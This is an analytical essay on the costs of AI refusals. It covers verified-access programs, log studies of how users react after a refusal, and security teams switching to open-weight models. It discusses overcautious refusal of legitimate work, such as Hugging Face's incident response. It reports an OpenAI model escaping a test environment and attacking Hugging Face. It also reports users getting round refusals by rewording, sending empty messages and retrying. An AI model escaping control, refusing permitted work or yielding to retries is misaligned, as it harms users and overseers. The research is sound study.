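Still, the study gives reason to doubt that the models accepted a claim of authority as a good justification. Campbell and colleagues suggest that justifying a request may mark it as sensitive, or that models have learned to associate such claims with attackers, who often make them falsely. Either would be understandable, because an attacker can make the claim as easily as a defender.

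A model that reacts this way can still be wrong nearly every time. Suppose one request in 1,000 comes from an attacker, and that 30% of attackers claim to have permission but only 6% of honest users do. A request with that claim is then about five times as likely as the average request to come from an attacker, but the chance is still only about one in 200. A model that refused all such requests would be wrong about 99.5% of the time.

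The three models are now old, and companies have since put separate classifiers in front of their strongest models, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current assistants. A suppression comment works because the developer already has authority over the code, but an assistant still can't confirm a user's authority from the words of a request, so the company has to check it some other way.

### Verified access at OpenAI

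OpenAI began a trial of Trusted Access for Cyber on February 5, 2026, the day it released GPT-5.3-Codex. People who wanted to do potentially high-risk security work could ask for access based on their identity and trustworthiness. OpenAI acknowledged that earlier restrictions had made honest work harder. Researchers who needed even more permissive models could express interest in a separate invitation-only program.

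By August, the program had two levels, according to *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model*, a guide for developers. Daybreak Blue covers defensive work, such as analyzing malware and looking for flaws in one's own code. Daybreak Red covers attacks made with the system owner's permission, such as penetration tests. Approval for Blue depends on an identity check and the stated use, and typically takes several business days. Users without a hardware security key, a small device that proves who is logging in, lose access to the Daybreak models.

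The same guide describes how some users whose accounts OpenAI's classifier had wrongly flagged sometimes couldn't complete the verification that was supposed to help them. An analyzer would have a similar problem if it allowed suppression comments only in files without warnings. The guide relies on users' reports and doesn't show how many accounts this affected.

### Verified access at Anthropic

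Anthropic acknowledges in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that its general models "block most cyber work". Security professionals can apply for exceptions through the Cyber Verification Program, which Anthropic divided into three levels in October. The details below come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
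|---|---|---|---|
| Work it allows | Analyzing malware, responding to attacks, checking whether a flaw is real | Authorized penetration tests, writing code that exploits flaws | Authorized tests of systems such as power grids and transfers between banks |
| Who can apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government |
| Approved users | No default limit for organizations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
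| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer because of high demand | None |

Some activities remain forbidden at every level, including extortion and the mass destruction of data. Anthropic warns that approved users may still get refusals for permitted work. The program leaves the safeguards for biology and other fields in place.

An approved exception is much narrower than a typical warning suppression. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an email to a customer in September, limited the exception to one organization and the uses described in its application, and Anthropic reserved the right to withdraw it. A suppression comment has no such conditions and stays until somebody deletes it.

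Applicants also give up some privacy. Individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, an outside company, Persona, holds the pictures, and Anthropic can look at them when necessary, for instance to review an appeal, but doesn't copy them.

Anthropic also requires participants to let it keep their data so it can look for misuse. This can be a serious obstacle for a company whose contracts forbid outsiders from storing its code. In April, organizations whose agreements barred Anthropic from storing their data couldn't join, according to the application form, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*. Organizations with an exemption for the Fable or Mythos models can now join without data retention, but only for work on their own systems.

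Each level also has security requirements, because a stolen account would give the thief the owner's exceptions. Defense Access currently requires multi-factor login and new API keys at least every seven days. From December 15, 2026, it will no longer allow API keys and will require phishing-resistant login.

### Who is left out

The consultant who wants to test a hospital's network could find it hard to qualify for an exception. Writing an exploit requires Red Team Access, which isn't open to individuals. The consultant could apply as a firm, which would be considered if the firm itself had a suitable accreditation or recent public credit for discovering a flaw. Without either, a small firm must have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two testers with recognized certificates, which rules out a consultant who works alone. Even after approval, the firm needs separate permission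 to work for clients, which takes about another week.

Other groups face limits regardless of their skills. People on Anthropic's free plan can't apply, and companies can't yet get permission to sell a product in which customers give the model their own instructions. Anthropic is also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, and it considers whether a government could force an organization to hand over its access. An honest security team may therefore be turned down because of where it works.

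The programs also poorly suit people who only occasionally do security work. In November 2026, a product engineer asked Claude Code for easy ways to make a product more secure. Claude Code found a problem that needed a one-line fix, but a safeguard then stopped the work. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), the engineer objects to waiting days for an answer, handing over an ID and losing any exemption from data retention. The last complaint is only partly right, because some organizations can keep their exemption. The engineer finished the job with an open-weight model instead of applying.

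Anthropic says that ordinary secure development doesn't require the program. But techtipsy also wanted to know whether published attacks would work against the product, which is closer to the work Anthropic restricts. So the refusal may have been at least partly intentional, though that made no difference to the engineer.

Users who are wrongly refused often are probably more likely to apply for an exception. If an application takes two hours and each wrong refusal wastes ten minutes, the exception must prevent 12 refusals to make up the time. A professional who gets three a day would reach that within a week. An engineer who gets one every two months would need two years, and might reasonably be unwilling to send in a passport even if the form took five minutes.

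Verification can still make the check more accurate for everyone else. Suppose 950 professionals and 50 attackers ask for exploit code each day. If the company refuses them all, 95% of the refusals are wrong. If 800 of the professionals get verified and the company answers them, it refuses only 200 people, and the share of wrong refusals falls to 75% without any change to the classifier. But the company still refuses the 150 professionals who couldn't qualify or didn't think verification was worth the trouble, and an attacker who gets hold of a verified account gains far more than before.

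Exceptions are rarer in biology. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* confirmed that the Fable models would continue to block professional biology and drug development. The company was working with the US government to set up an access program for life scientists and had enrolled the first participants. By September, Anthropic had said that the program would cover Claude Mythos 5.1's advanced biology abilities and that it expected to open enrollment soon.

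OpenAI acknowledges in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. It offers exceptions in biology only to selected institutions that have service agreements with it, after considering their biosafety and security controls and what they want to do. A toxicologist whose employer has no such agreement can't get an exception through this program, even if the assistant refuses many harmless questions.

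## What users do right after a refusal

Applying for an exception takes days, so most people who get a refusal will probably do something quicker, such as rewording the request, changing the subject, closing the chat or trying another assistant. The most detailed evidence comes from old chat logs, which Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used to estimate how often a refusal ends a conversation. Refusals cut many conversations short, but most users who continued were still seeking the same answer.

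### Why a simple comparison misleads

Comparing how many users continue the conversation after a refusal with how many continue after an answer may not isolate the effect of the refusal, because people who make risky requests may be less likely to continue whatever the reply.

Suppose 100 people ask an AI assistant for offensive jokes and 100 ask for help with an essay. Whether or not the assistant refuses, 20% of the first group and 60% of the second send another message. The assistant refuses 80 of the joke requests and, by mistake, 20 of the essay requests. Of the 100 people it refuses, 28 send another message, compared with 52 of the 100 it answers. Refusals appear to lower the share of people who send another message by 24 percentage points, even though they had no effect on it.

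Users of Koala, an early open-weight model, were 21 percentage points less likely to continue the conversation after a refusal than after an answer. Once Kireyev allowed for differences between the requests, the gap shrank to about 3 points, which could be due to chance.

### One request, two replies

A language model's output is partly random, so the model may refuse a request in one conversation and answer the same request in another. If chance alone decides which user gets the refusal, the refusal causes any difference in what the two users do next.

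Kireyev looked for such cases in two public collections of chats. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a demonstration site where people tried out models in 2023. WildChat comes from a site that offered free access to OpenAI's models from 2023 to 2025 in exchange for permission to collect the chats.

1. Another language model reads the first reply in each conversation and labels it as a refusal or not.
2. A moderation tool scores each opening request for risk from 0 to 1, and Kireyev keeps those above 0.01.
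3. A program finds requests with similar content and risk scores, some of which the model refused and some of which it answered.
4. Kireyev compares how often the two groups of users sent another message. Any message counts, even an empty one.

Two conversations with the model Vicuna-13b opened with the same request for a gangster's speech, "a little more violent". The user sent nothing more in the conversation where Vicuna refused, but continued in the one where it complied. One pair proves little, but comparing many pairs would give a better estimate of the effect. For example, if 30 of 100 users continued after an answer and 20 of 100 after a refusal of the same request, the refusals would have lowered the continuation rate by 10 percentage points.

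Close matches are scarce, so the main estimates use all the conversations above the risk cutoff. A statistical model predicts the chance m that a user would have carried on after an answer, given the text of the request and its risk score. If Y is 1 when the user did carry on and 0 when they didn't, the effect of refusal is roughly the average of

Y − m

over all the refused conversations. A further correction uses the answered conversations to reduce errors in m. For example, one user asked GPT-4-Turbo for a cartoon plot in which a character hypnotizes her cousin. The model refused, and the user sent nothing more. The predicted chance of carrying on after an answer was 29%, so this conversation contributes −0.29 to the average. The same request appears ten times in the data, and GPT-4-Turbo refused it nine times.

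### A loss of 3 to 17 points

Kireyev studied 15 models in 19 samples, because some models appear in more than one set of chats. Thirteen samples had enough data for a reasonably precise estimate, and in seven of those, refusals clearly reduced the share of users who carried on. The first two columns of percentages below follow from Kireyev's published estimates.

| Sample | Would have carried on after an answer | Carried on after a refusal | Loss in points (95% interval) |
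|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 34% | 17% | 17.4 (6.5 to 28.3) |
| GPT-4-Turbo, November 2023 | 27% | 14% | 13.4 (7.1 to 19.7) |
| Vicuna-33b | 30% | 18% | 11.9 (7.7 to 16.0) |
| GPT-4-Turbo, January 2024 | 31% | 21% | 9.8 (4.9 to 14.8) |
| GPT-4o, general traffic | 18% | 10% | 7.6 (2.7 to 12.6) |
| Vicuna-13b | 30% | 22% | 7.1 (1.4 to 12.7) |
| GPT-4o, risky traffic | 10% | 7% | 2.9 (1.5 to 4.4) |

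Most of these users would have stopped after one reply even if they had got an answer, but a refusal cut the share who continued by between a quarter and a half.

The loss fell from 17.4 to 13.4 to 9.8 points across the three GPT-4 releases, but the intervals overlap so much that the decline could be chance. The chats also date from different months, so the decline may reflect a change in users rather than OpenAI learning to refuse more gracefully.

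The gap between the two GPT-4o samples is also hard to interpret. One sample is ordinary traffic and the other was chosen for risky requests, but Kireyev applied the same risk cutoff to both before estimating the effect. Above that cutoff, the typical request was slightly riskier in the general sample, so the gap may not mean that people with riskier requests mind refusals less. The intervals overlap here too. It is safer to conclude, as Kireyev does, that the effect of a refusal depends partly on who the users are, so a company has to measure it on its own traffic rather than rely on a figure for the model.

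The other six samples showed no clear effect. In the sample for the newest model, GPT-4.1-mini, a refusal lowered the share of users who continued by an estimated 0.2 percentage points. But the published figures imply that only about 2% of that model's users would have continued after an answer, so a refusal could hardly have lowered the share by more than 2 points. This result therefore can't show that people had become more tolerant of refusals by 2025.

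Kireyev also repeated the analysis using a different program to label the refusals. The losses for the three GPT-4 releases shrank to 13.8, 11.8 and 6.8 points but remained clear. Vicuna-13b's loss fell to 1.8 points and could be due to chance, while Llama-13b, which had shown no effect, now showed a small loss. The split between seven and six therefore depends partly on what counts as a refusal.

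### Users who try again

In the GPT-3.5-turbo sample, users seemed 8.2 percentage points more likely to continue the conversation after a refusal. The interval runs from -5.9 to 22.2, so there may be no real effect. But the messages these users sent help explain how a refusal could prolong a conversation.

Kireyev had a language model sort the follow-up messages by purpose. The table leaves out empty messages.

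| Purpose of the message | After a refusal, all 13 samples | After an answer, all 13 samples | After a refusal, GPT-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat, reword or refine the request | 58.3% | 82.8% | 60.8% |
| Get round the safeguards or escalate | 19.5% | 6.5% | 17.3% |
| Start a new topic | 9.8% | 7.8% | 8.2% |
| Complain | 8.1% | 1.0% | 10.7% |
| Other | 4.3% | 1.9% | 3.0% |

For GPT-3.5-turbo, 78% of the non-empty messages after a refusal retried or escalated the refused request. This figure alone doesn't show unusual persistence, because people also tend to stay on the same subject after an answer, for instance by asking for a funnier version of a speech. Attempts to get round the safeguards are better evidence. They made up 17.3% of messages after a refusal by GPT-3.5-turbo and 4.6% after an answer.

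Empty messages made up 41% of all follow-ups after a refusal by GPT-3.5-turbo, compared with 1.3% after an answer. Sending one makes the model reply again, and in the conversations Kireyev checked, the new reply often contained what the model had just refused to write. If every empty message was an attempt to get the refused content, about 87% of follow-ups after a refusal were attempts to get the model to do what it had refused.

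Retrying works because of the same randomness that makes the study possible. If a model refuses a request nine times in ten and each attempt is independent, a user who tries seven times has a 52% chance of getting an answer. Such refusals stop an honest user who gives up after the first one, but a patient attacker can get past them.

A few very persistent users may explain much of the GPT-3.5-turbo result. When Kireyev compared only requests from different users, the apparent gain shrank to 1.9 points, again with an interval that included zero.

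These findings fit the prediction that people work around a check before they leave. They also mean that the first table may understate the loss of satisfied use, because a user who sends five angry rewordings and then gives up counts as having carried on.

### What the logs can't show

The outcome can also overstate the losses. A user who closes the chat, opens a new one and asks again counts as lost, although they are still using the assistant. This may be common, since at least three quarters of the closest matches in the three largest WildChat samples paired two conversations from the same internet address. In one such pair, someone sent GPT-4-Turbo practically the same question about a war game twice in a month. The conversation ended when the model refused and continued when it answered. If the refusal came first, the study counted the user as lost even though they had come back and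 asked again.

A user's silence is hard to interpret even after the assistant has answered. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, a 2025 study of WildChat, notes that people may end a conversation because they have what they wanted or because they have given up.

For over-refusal, a bigger problem is that Kireyev doesn't separate wrong refusals from right ones. The risk cutoff is so low that the pool includes an exam question about a facial nerve, but it also includes well-known scripts for getting around safeguards. The estimates therefore average the reactions of people the model wrongly refused with those of people it rightly refused. An honest user might leave sooner out of annoyance or stay to explain, and the averages are compatible with either.

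The users weren't typical either. Kireyev warns that both sites attracted enthusiasts and testers, and advises against applying the numbers to consumer products. People who visit a free site to see what a model will do have little reason to keep using it, and some come to test its limits.

The method also works worst on the strictest models. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of its risky requests, many of them so predictably that too few were answered for comparison. Today's separate safety classifiers could cause the same problem. If a classifier gives the same request the same score every time, no user gets an answer by chance, so there is nothing to compare.

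### Votes against refusals

Another set of reactions comes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people send a request to two models and vote for the better reply or declare a tie. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analyzed 49,938 single-request comparisons from the site.

| Type of reply | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Refusal for lack of ability or information | 16% | 46% | 39% |
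| Refusal on ethical or safety grounds | 8% | 51% | 41% |

When users compared an ethical refusal directly with an ordinary answer, they picked the refusal only 4% of the time. They were more forgiving when a model said it couldn't do something, such as look up the current gold price. Both replies leave the user without an answer, so the difference suggests that people also dislike being judged. Users picked longer ethical refusals more often, which is consistent with the experiments on refusal wording.

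About 70% of the requests that drew ethical refusals passed OpenAI's moderation tool without a flag. Many of these were jokes or questions about cheating in video games. Refusals of unflagged requests won 7% of votes, and refusals of flagged requests won only 11%. Voters therefore favored refusals that were probably justified only slightly more often than those that probably weren't.

Voting against a model is also very different from leaving it. The voter gives up nothing and already has the other model's reply on the screen. Someone who asks two models for a rude limerick and gets it from only one will naturally vote for that one, but might still use the other for their tax return the next day. Pasch's figures measure which reply people prefer when they can have both, so they are weak evidence of how many refusals people would tolerate before leaving.

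### Evidence on newer assistants

The public WildChat logs end in July 2025, before the current models and their classifiers. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) uses newer chats, from March to May 2026 on the platform compar:IA, but it studies how waiting times affect users, not how refusals do.

In the most recent experiment, *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 Americans each rated 18 replies, of which none, two or four were refusals. The answers came from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants rated their satisfaction with unexplained refusals at about 1.2 out of 5, lower than for false answers. Explaining the refusals raised the score to 1.9 when there were two, but made no clear difference when there were four.

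Yet participants' overall opinion of the assistant, including whether they intended to use it again, was about the same whether they saw no refusals, two or four, so people can apparently dislike each refusal without thinking less of the assistant.

There are reasons not to rely on this result. The refusals were for lack of information, and Arena voters minded such refusals less than those on ethical grounds. The participants were paid to finish and didn't need the answers. Half of the replies in the version without refusals were deliberately false, compared with seven of 18 in the version with four refusals. The lower share of false replies in the version with the most refusals may have offset some of the annoyance.

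Refusals can hurt more when the conversation matters to the user. Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, surveyed 53 people and interviewed 16 about refusals in mental health support. One user mentioned that alcohol affected them more as they got older. When the assistant replied that it couldn't give medical advice, the user felt it was no longer on their side. Another was angry when ChatGPT stopped a conversation and told them to seek help, but later decided it had been right. A count of messages sent in the next few minutes would miss that change of mind. The study didn't measure how many people stopped using an assistant.

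### Leaving for good

Studies of current AI assistants have not followed users after they closed the chat, but a study of an older, much simpler program did. *A Conversation Analysis of Non-Progress and Coping Strategies* (Li, Yeh et al., 2020) examined three months of conversations from 2017 between 1,685 people and a Taiwanese bank's chatbot. The chatbot often failed to understand a question, which leaves the user without help, much as a refusal does, but doesn't suggest that the user did anything wrong.

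Users tried again on the same subject after 35% of the failures, for example by rewording the message or adding words. They stayed away for more than ten days after about 18% of failures, which was the study's definition of abandoning the chatbot. The risk of abandonment was 14.9% after a first failure and 25.9% after a second in a row. It dropped sharply after four, probably because only the most persistent users were left by then.

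Kireyev also cites the study's finding that 45% of lasting departures came after a single failure. The average user had only 1.7 sessions with the chatbot, so many would never have returned anyway, and the figure doesn't prove that one mistake drives people away. If 12 of every 100 users left after a successful exchange and 15 after a failure, the failure would explain only three of the 15 departures. Li and colleagues don't report the actual comparison, which would show how much the failures mattered. The bank's customers could also turn to its website, its staff or a local branch, which made the chatbot easy to give up.

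Users who end a conversation may still come back later, which also makes it hard to say how much refusals hurt a modern assistant. Suppose an assistant refuses 1% of a million conversations, and each refusal lowers the chance of another message by 10 percentage points. About 1,000 conversations, or 0.1% of the total, then end early. Kireyev's method would give the same result whether those users all came back the next morning or all cancelled their subscriptions, though the company would lose almost nothing in the first case and 1,000 customers in the second.

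## Moving to models with fewer safeguards

A user can take a refused request to another model, including an open-weight model that runs without the original company's controls. Several security teams did this in 2026. The best-known case is Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets and needed help investigating a break-in. Nobody appears to have measured how many people change models because of refusals, and most of the known growth in open-weight model use has other explanations.

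### Going without an analyzer, replacing an assistant

Developers can easily drop an analyzer because doing so usually has no immediate downside. The program still builds, and the false alarms stop. More bugs may get through, but they show up weeks later, and the developer rarely learns which ones the analyzer would have caught.

A user who gets a refusal still has the task to do. If an assistant refuses to translate a contract, the user has to translate it by hand, give up or find another model. Wrong refusals therefore give people a stronger reason to look for a replacement than false alarms do.

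Whether they switch depends largely on time. Let h be the hours a task takes by hand, a the hours it takes with another model, including checking the results, and s the hours needed to set that model up. Switching saves time if

s + a < h.

Suppose a task takes 60 hours by hand and 8 with another model. A company that already runs its own models might need two hours to set one up, so switching saves 50 hours. A company that must first wait three weeks for new machines would do better to start the task by hand. A company with an urgent task also can't wait for slower remedies, such as applying for verified access.

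Setting up a replacement model can be very quick. When the Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, Willison tried it by giving an existing program a new address, key and model name (*Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). This works because Moonshot's service accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI's. The programming agent OpenCode connects to more than 75 model providers, according to *Escape Velocity*.

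But this kind of switch sends the user's data to another company, and a team that uses several providers has more keys to protect. In October 2026 somebody broke into a service that OpenCode runs for teams that share access to models. The breach may have exposed keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. Poireault (2026), in *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google*, reports that it affected 1.4% of the service's users, but doesn't connect it with refusals. Those users were advised to replace their keys.

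### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, attackers used a malicious dataset to run code on Hugging Face's machines. They stole passwords and other credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the attacker as a swarm of AI agents that carried out many thousands of actions. The company's monitoring, which uses language models to sort security alerts, detected the break-in.

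The security team then planned to have AI agents use its log of more than 17,000 events to reconstruct the timeline of the attack, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys.

The team first tried frontier models through commercial APIs. It had to send them large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face explains that these safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

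The team instead ran the analysis on its own machines, using GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. With AI, the team finished in hours what would usually take days. Running the model in-house also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company. That would have been a good reason to use an in-house model even without a refusal, but the team had tried hosted models first and switched because they refused.

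Hugging Face published its account on July 16 without knowing which model had attacked it. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models had carried out the attack after escaping from a test environment (Sherman, 2026, *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*).

By most standards these refusals were wrong. Anthropic, for example, publicly lists log analysis and incident response as benign cybersecurity uses. If the team tried an Anthropic model, the block was a mistake by the company's own definition. But Hugging Face didn't name the providers, and another company might have meant to block requests that contained working attack code.

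It is also unclear how much harm the refusals did. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026) says that the change of model delayed the response. Hugging Face doesn't mention a delay, or how long the team spent on hosted models before giving up on them. The team may have lost an afternoon or only a few minutes.

Hugging Face had an interest in the story because its business depends on open models. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, has opposed restrictions on them. In *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, Forlini (2026) quotes Delangue's argument that responders can't have their tools "refusing to examine malicious payloads" or their accounts flagged during an attack. Still, Hugging Face wrote that the case was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models, and it sent its feedback to the providers.

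David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, argued that American models shouldn't refuse tasks that Chinese models handle. Sherman said that if the United States had banned Chinese models, Hugging Face would have had only the American models that had blocked its work. That slightly overstates the problem, because the team could also have worked by hand or tried a weaker American open-weight model, though either would probably have taken longer or produced worse results.

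### A security review without an emergency

A second case shows that people may switch even when nothing is urgent. Andrew Ng, co-founder of the online course company Coursera, had just released an open-source AI agent called OpenWorker with a colleague and wanted to check it for security holes. In *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, Ng (2026) writes that the team asked both Claude Code, running Fable 5, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, to examine the code.

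Codex mapped out ways to attack the program but refused to go beyond a certain point. Claude Code apparently offered to continue with a weaker model. The team turned to two open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, and completed the review.

Fable 5's usual fallback was Claude Opus 4.8. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that GLM-5.2 was less capable than Opus 4.8 at cybersecurity. So Ng's team may have turned down a stronger model than GLM-5.2, one of the models it used. Offering a weaker model as a fallback may not keep users who have lost patience with the company's safeguards or who expect that model to refuse too.

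Ng also had OpenWorker to promote, which the team used to run the open-weight models. The letter presents the episode as a reason to support both open models and open agents.

### One task, a second model or a departure

After a refusal, a user can take that one task elsewhere, use a second model for all such tasks, or stop using the first assistant altogether. Suppose a customer sends 1,000 requests a month at ten cents each, and 20 of them concern security. If the assistant refuses a security request, the company loses ten cents in revenue if the customer takes only that request elsewhere, $2 a month if they move all their security requests, and $100 a month if they leave.

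| What the customer does | What the company loses |
|---|---|
| Takes one month's security requests elsewhere | $2, once |
| Uses a second model for all security requests | $2 a month |
| Leaves | $100 a month |

Ng's team moved one review to another model. The engineer techtipsy also moved one task, using an open-weight model to finish securing a product instead of applying for verified access. Hugging Face moved a single task too, but later advised other companies to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack. None of the three reported that anyone had stopped using hosted models.

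Bianco, who writes for Cisco's security research group Talos, likewise recommends a second model. Bianco calls the time that security teams lose when safeguards meant for the general public block their work a "safety penalty". After each refusal, an analyst has to go back to doing the work by hand, while an attacker with an unrestricted model loses no time. Bianco advises teams to track how often their model refuses, and to either keep their own fallback or use a model that doesn't refuse.

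Many teams would find this harder than Hugging Face did. Bianco points out that the company's business is hosting open-weight models and that it could switch at short notice. A commenter on Hugging Face's post asked whether a small company would need a very expensive server to do the same. Another replied that four "sparks", apparently Nvidia's small desktop machines, could run GLM-5.2 well enough. Even so, a team would have to buy the machines and learn to use them before an attack.

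### How far behind open-weight models are

A second model is useful only if it can do the work. In 2023 open-weight models were much weaker than the best hosted ones. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* gives Meta's Llama-2-70B a combined score of 39.9 on four tests, compared with 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. By December 2024 the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1, close to GPT-4o's 95.5.

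Recent comparisons usually express the gap as time. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, finds the first public proprietary model that matched an open-weight model's score on a general index. As of December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the current leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on November 4, and it grew by a day each day after that because no better open-weight model appeared.

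| Comparison | Best open-weight model | How far behind |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, general ability, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, general ability, American models only, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, cybersecurity, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, cybersecurity, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |

The cybersecurity figures matter more for the cases above. Barry reports the result from the research group Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The figure from the UK institute, AISI, comes from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which combines 70 short tasks with simulated attacks on whole networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as a model released four months earlier, but on the network attacks it did only as well as one released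 nearly seven months earlier.

The best general model may also be a poor choice for security work. Maier (2026) describes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* how Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits before releasing the weights. A team that needs to test whether a flaw is real may find Kimi less useful than they would expect from its overall score.

GLM-5.2 had few such limits. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the model refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks in a test by the nonprofit SaferAI. The UK institute found that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but that a few more attempts overcame the refusal.

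A smaller gap between open-weight and hosted models makes switching easier because the open-weight model can do more of the tasks. Suppose a security team has 100 tasks. The newest hosted model could do 90 of them, but it refuses one task in five regardless of difficulty, so it completes 72. An open-weight model that refuses none would complete 80 if it were three months behind the newest hosted model, 65 if it were six months behind, and 30 if it were a year behind.

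| How far the open-weight model is behind | Tasks done by the hosted model alone | Tasks done by the open-weight model alone | Tasks done if the open-weight model takes only the refused ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | 72 | 80 | 88 |
| Six months | 72 | 65 | 85 |
| One year | 72 | 30 | 78 |

If the hosted model could do H tasks without refusals and the open-weight model can do W, replacing the hosted model pays once it refuses more than

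1 − W/H

of its tasks. That is 67% when the gap is a year, 28% at six months and only 11% at three months. Keeping both models is best in every row, which may be why the published cases describe people adding a model rather than leaving. The calculation ignores the cost of running two models, and an open-weight model would help less if the refused tasks were harder than average.

Bianco makes a similar argument without figures, saying that frontier models used to be so much better that their refusals were worth tolerating, but that defenders increasingly put up with restrictions "without getting a capability edge in return". The tests support only part of this. The gap measured by the UK institute has narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it found through most of 2025. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* shows the average gap in general ability growing slightly, from around three months in October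 2025 to four in May 2026. In cybersecurity, CAISI still rated GLM-5.2 as significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

Public tests may also overstate the abilities of open-weight models. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were roughly four to six months behind where the test data were public, but eight to ten months behind where they were private. A company whose work looks nothing like a public test could find the replacement worse than it expected.

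### How many people switch, and why

The evidence that refusals make many people switch models is mostly remarks by people who hear complaints. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were getting high refusal rates from frontier models, but not how many of them switched. Ng mentions hearing from "a number of security officers" who were frustrated.

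The most direct statement comes from Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests to different AI models. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, Perla said that users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because its safeguards kept intervening. Perla would know what the company's customers ask for, but also earns money when people use several models. Those customers aren't typical, because they have already decided not to depend on one provider. Relying less on Claude could also mean moving anywhere from a tenth of their requests to nearly all of them.

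According to the security company ThreatDown, the number of new guardrail-free models published on Hugging Face rose from 75 in July 2025 to a peak of 822 in April 2026. This count doesn't measure how many people use the models, since one enthusiast can publish dozens of altered versions that hardly anyone downloads. Some people also want such models for purposes that hosted assistants rightly refuse. The peak came two months before Anthropic launched Fable 5 with its unusually wide safety margin, so that model's refusals can't explain the rise.

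Businesses also have other reasons to use open-weight models. In a November 2026 report, the Republican chairs of two US House committees concluded that American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because the models were cheap, easy to customize and good. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the programming tool Cursor as the report's examples. Avoiding refusals isn't among the three reasons, although a company could value customization partly because it makes refusals easier to remove.

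In the UK institute's tests, on tasks that both models always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. A company could therefore save more than half by switching, even if Opus never refused anything. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, also attributes their use to cost, but notes that many people still pay for the most intelligent closed model. Open-weight models aren't always cheaper, though. Willison notes that Kimi K3.1 Pro cost half as much as Claude Opus 5.5 but the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol.

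Companies can also drive users away with restrictions that have nothing to do with harmful requests. In early 2026 Anthropic stopped people from using their Claude login in other companies' programs, including OpenCode. *Escape Velocity* credits this with bringing OpenCode 18,000 new stars in two weeks on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and star projects they like. Starring a project takes little effort and doesn't show that anyone left Claude, but the episode suggests developers look for alternatives when a company limits how they can work. An analyst who saw only OpenCode's growth might have attributed it to refusals.

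Companies that route requests to different models could measure the effect of refusals much better than surveys or download counts. They can see when a model refuses, whether the customer sends the same request to another model, and where the customer's next ordinary request goes. Suppose 1,000 customers each get a refusal, and 300 of them immediately send the request to a second model. If 290 of those return to the first model for their next ordinary task, customers are mostly switching only for the refused task. If only 100 return, the company that refused is also losing ordinary requests, which is a much bigger problem.

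AI companies could look for returning customers too. In August 2026, Anthropic sharply reduced Fable 5's fallbacks in biology. If the earlier fallbacks had driven biologists away, those who had used Fable in June and then stopped should have come back at a higher rate than mathematicians who had stopped at the same time. Comparing the two groups would help separate the effect of the safeguards from that of price cuts and new features, which both groups received.

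## How operators adjust a check after complaints

A company can correct a check that annoys people with false alarms. Google has a simple rule for switching off a code analyzer, and it can mostly trust the developers who complain. Anthropic changed the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 three times between July and September 2026, and the first change followed a government order rather than users' complaints.

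### Google's "Not useful" button

Analyzer comments in Google's code review tool have a "Not useful" button, and clicking it files a bug report with the team that owns the analyzer. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* reports that developers clicked it about 250 times a day in January 2018. Google had 146 analyzers at the time, so each received fewer than two complaints a day on average, few enough for its owners to read them all.

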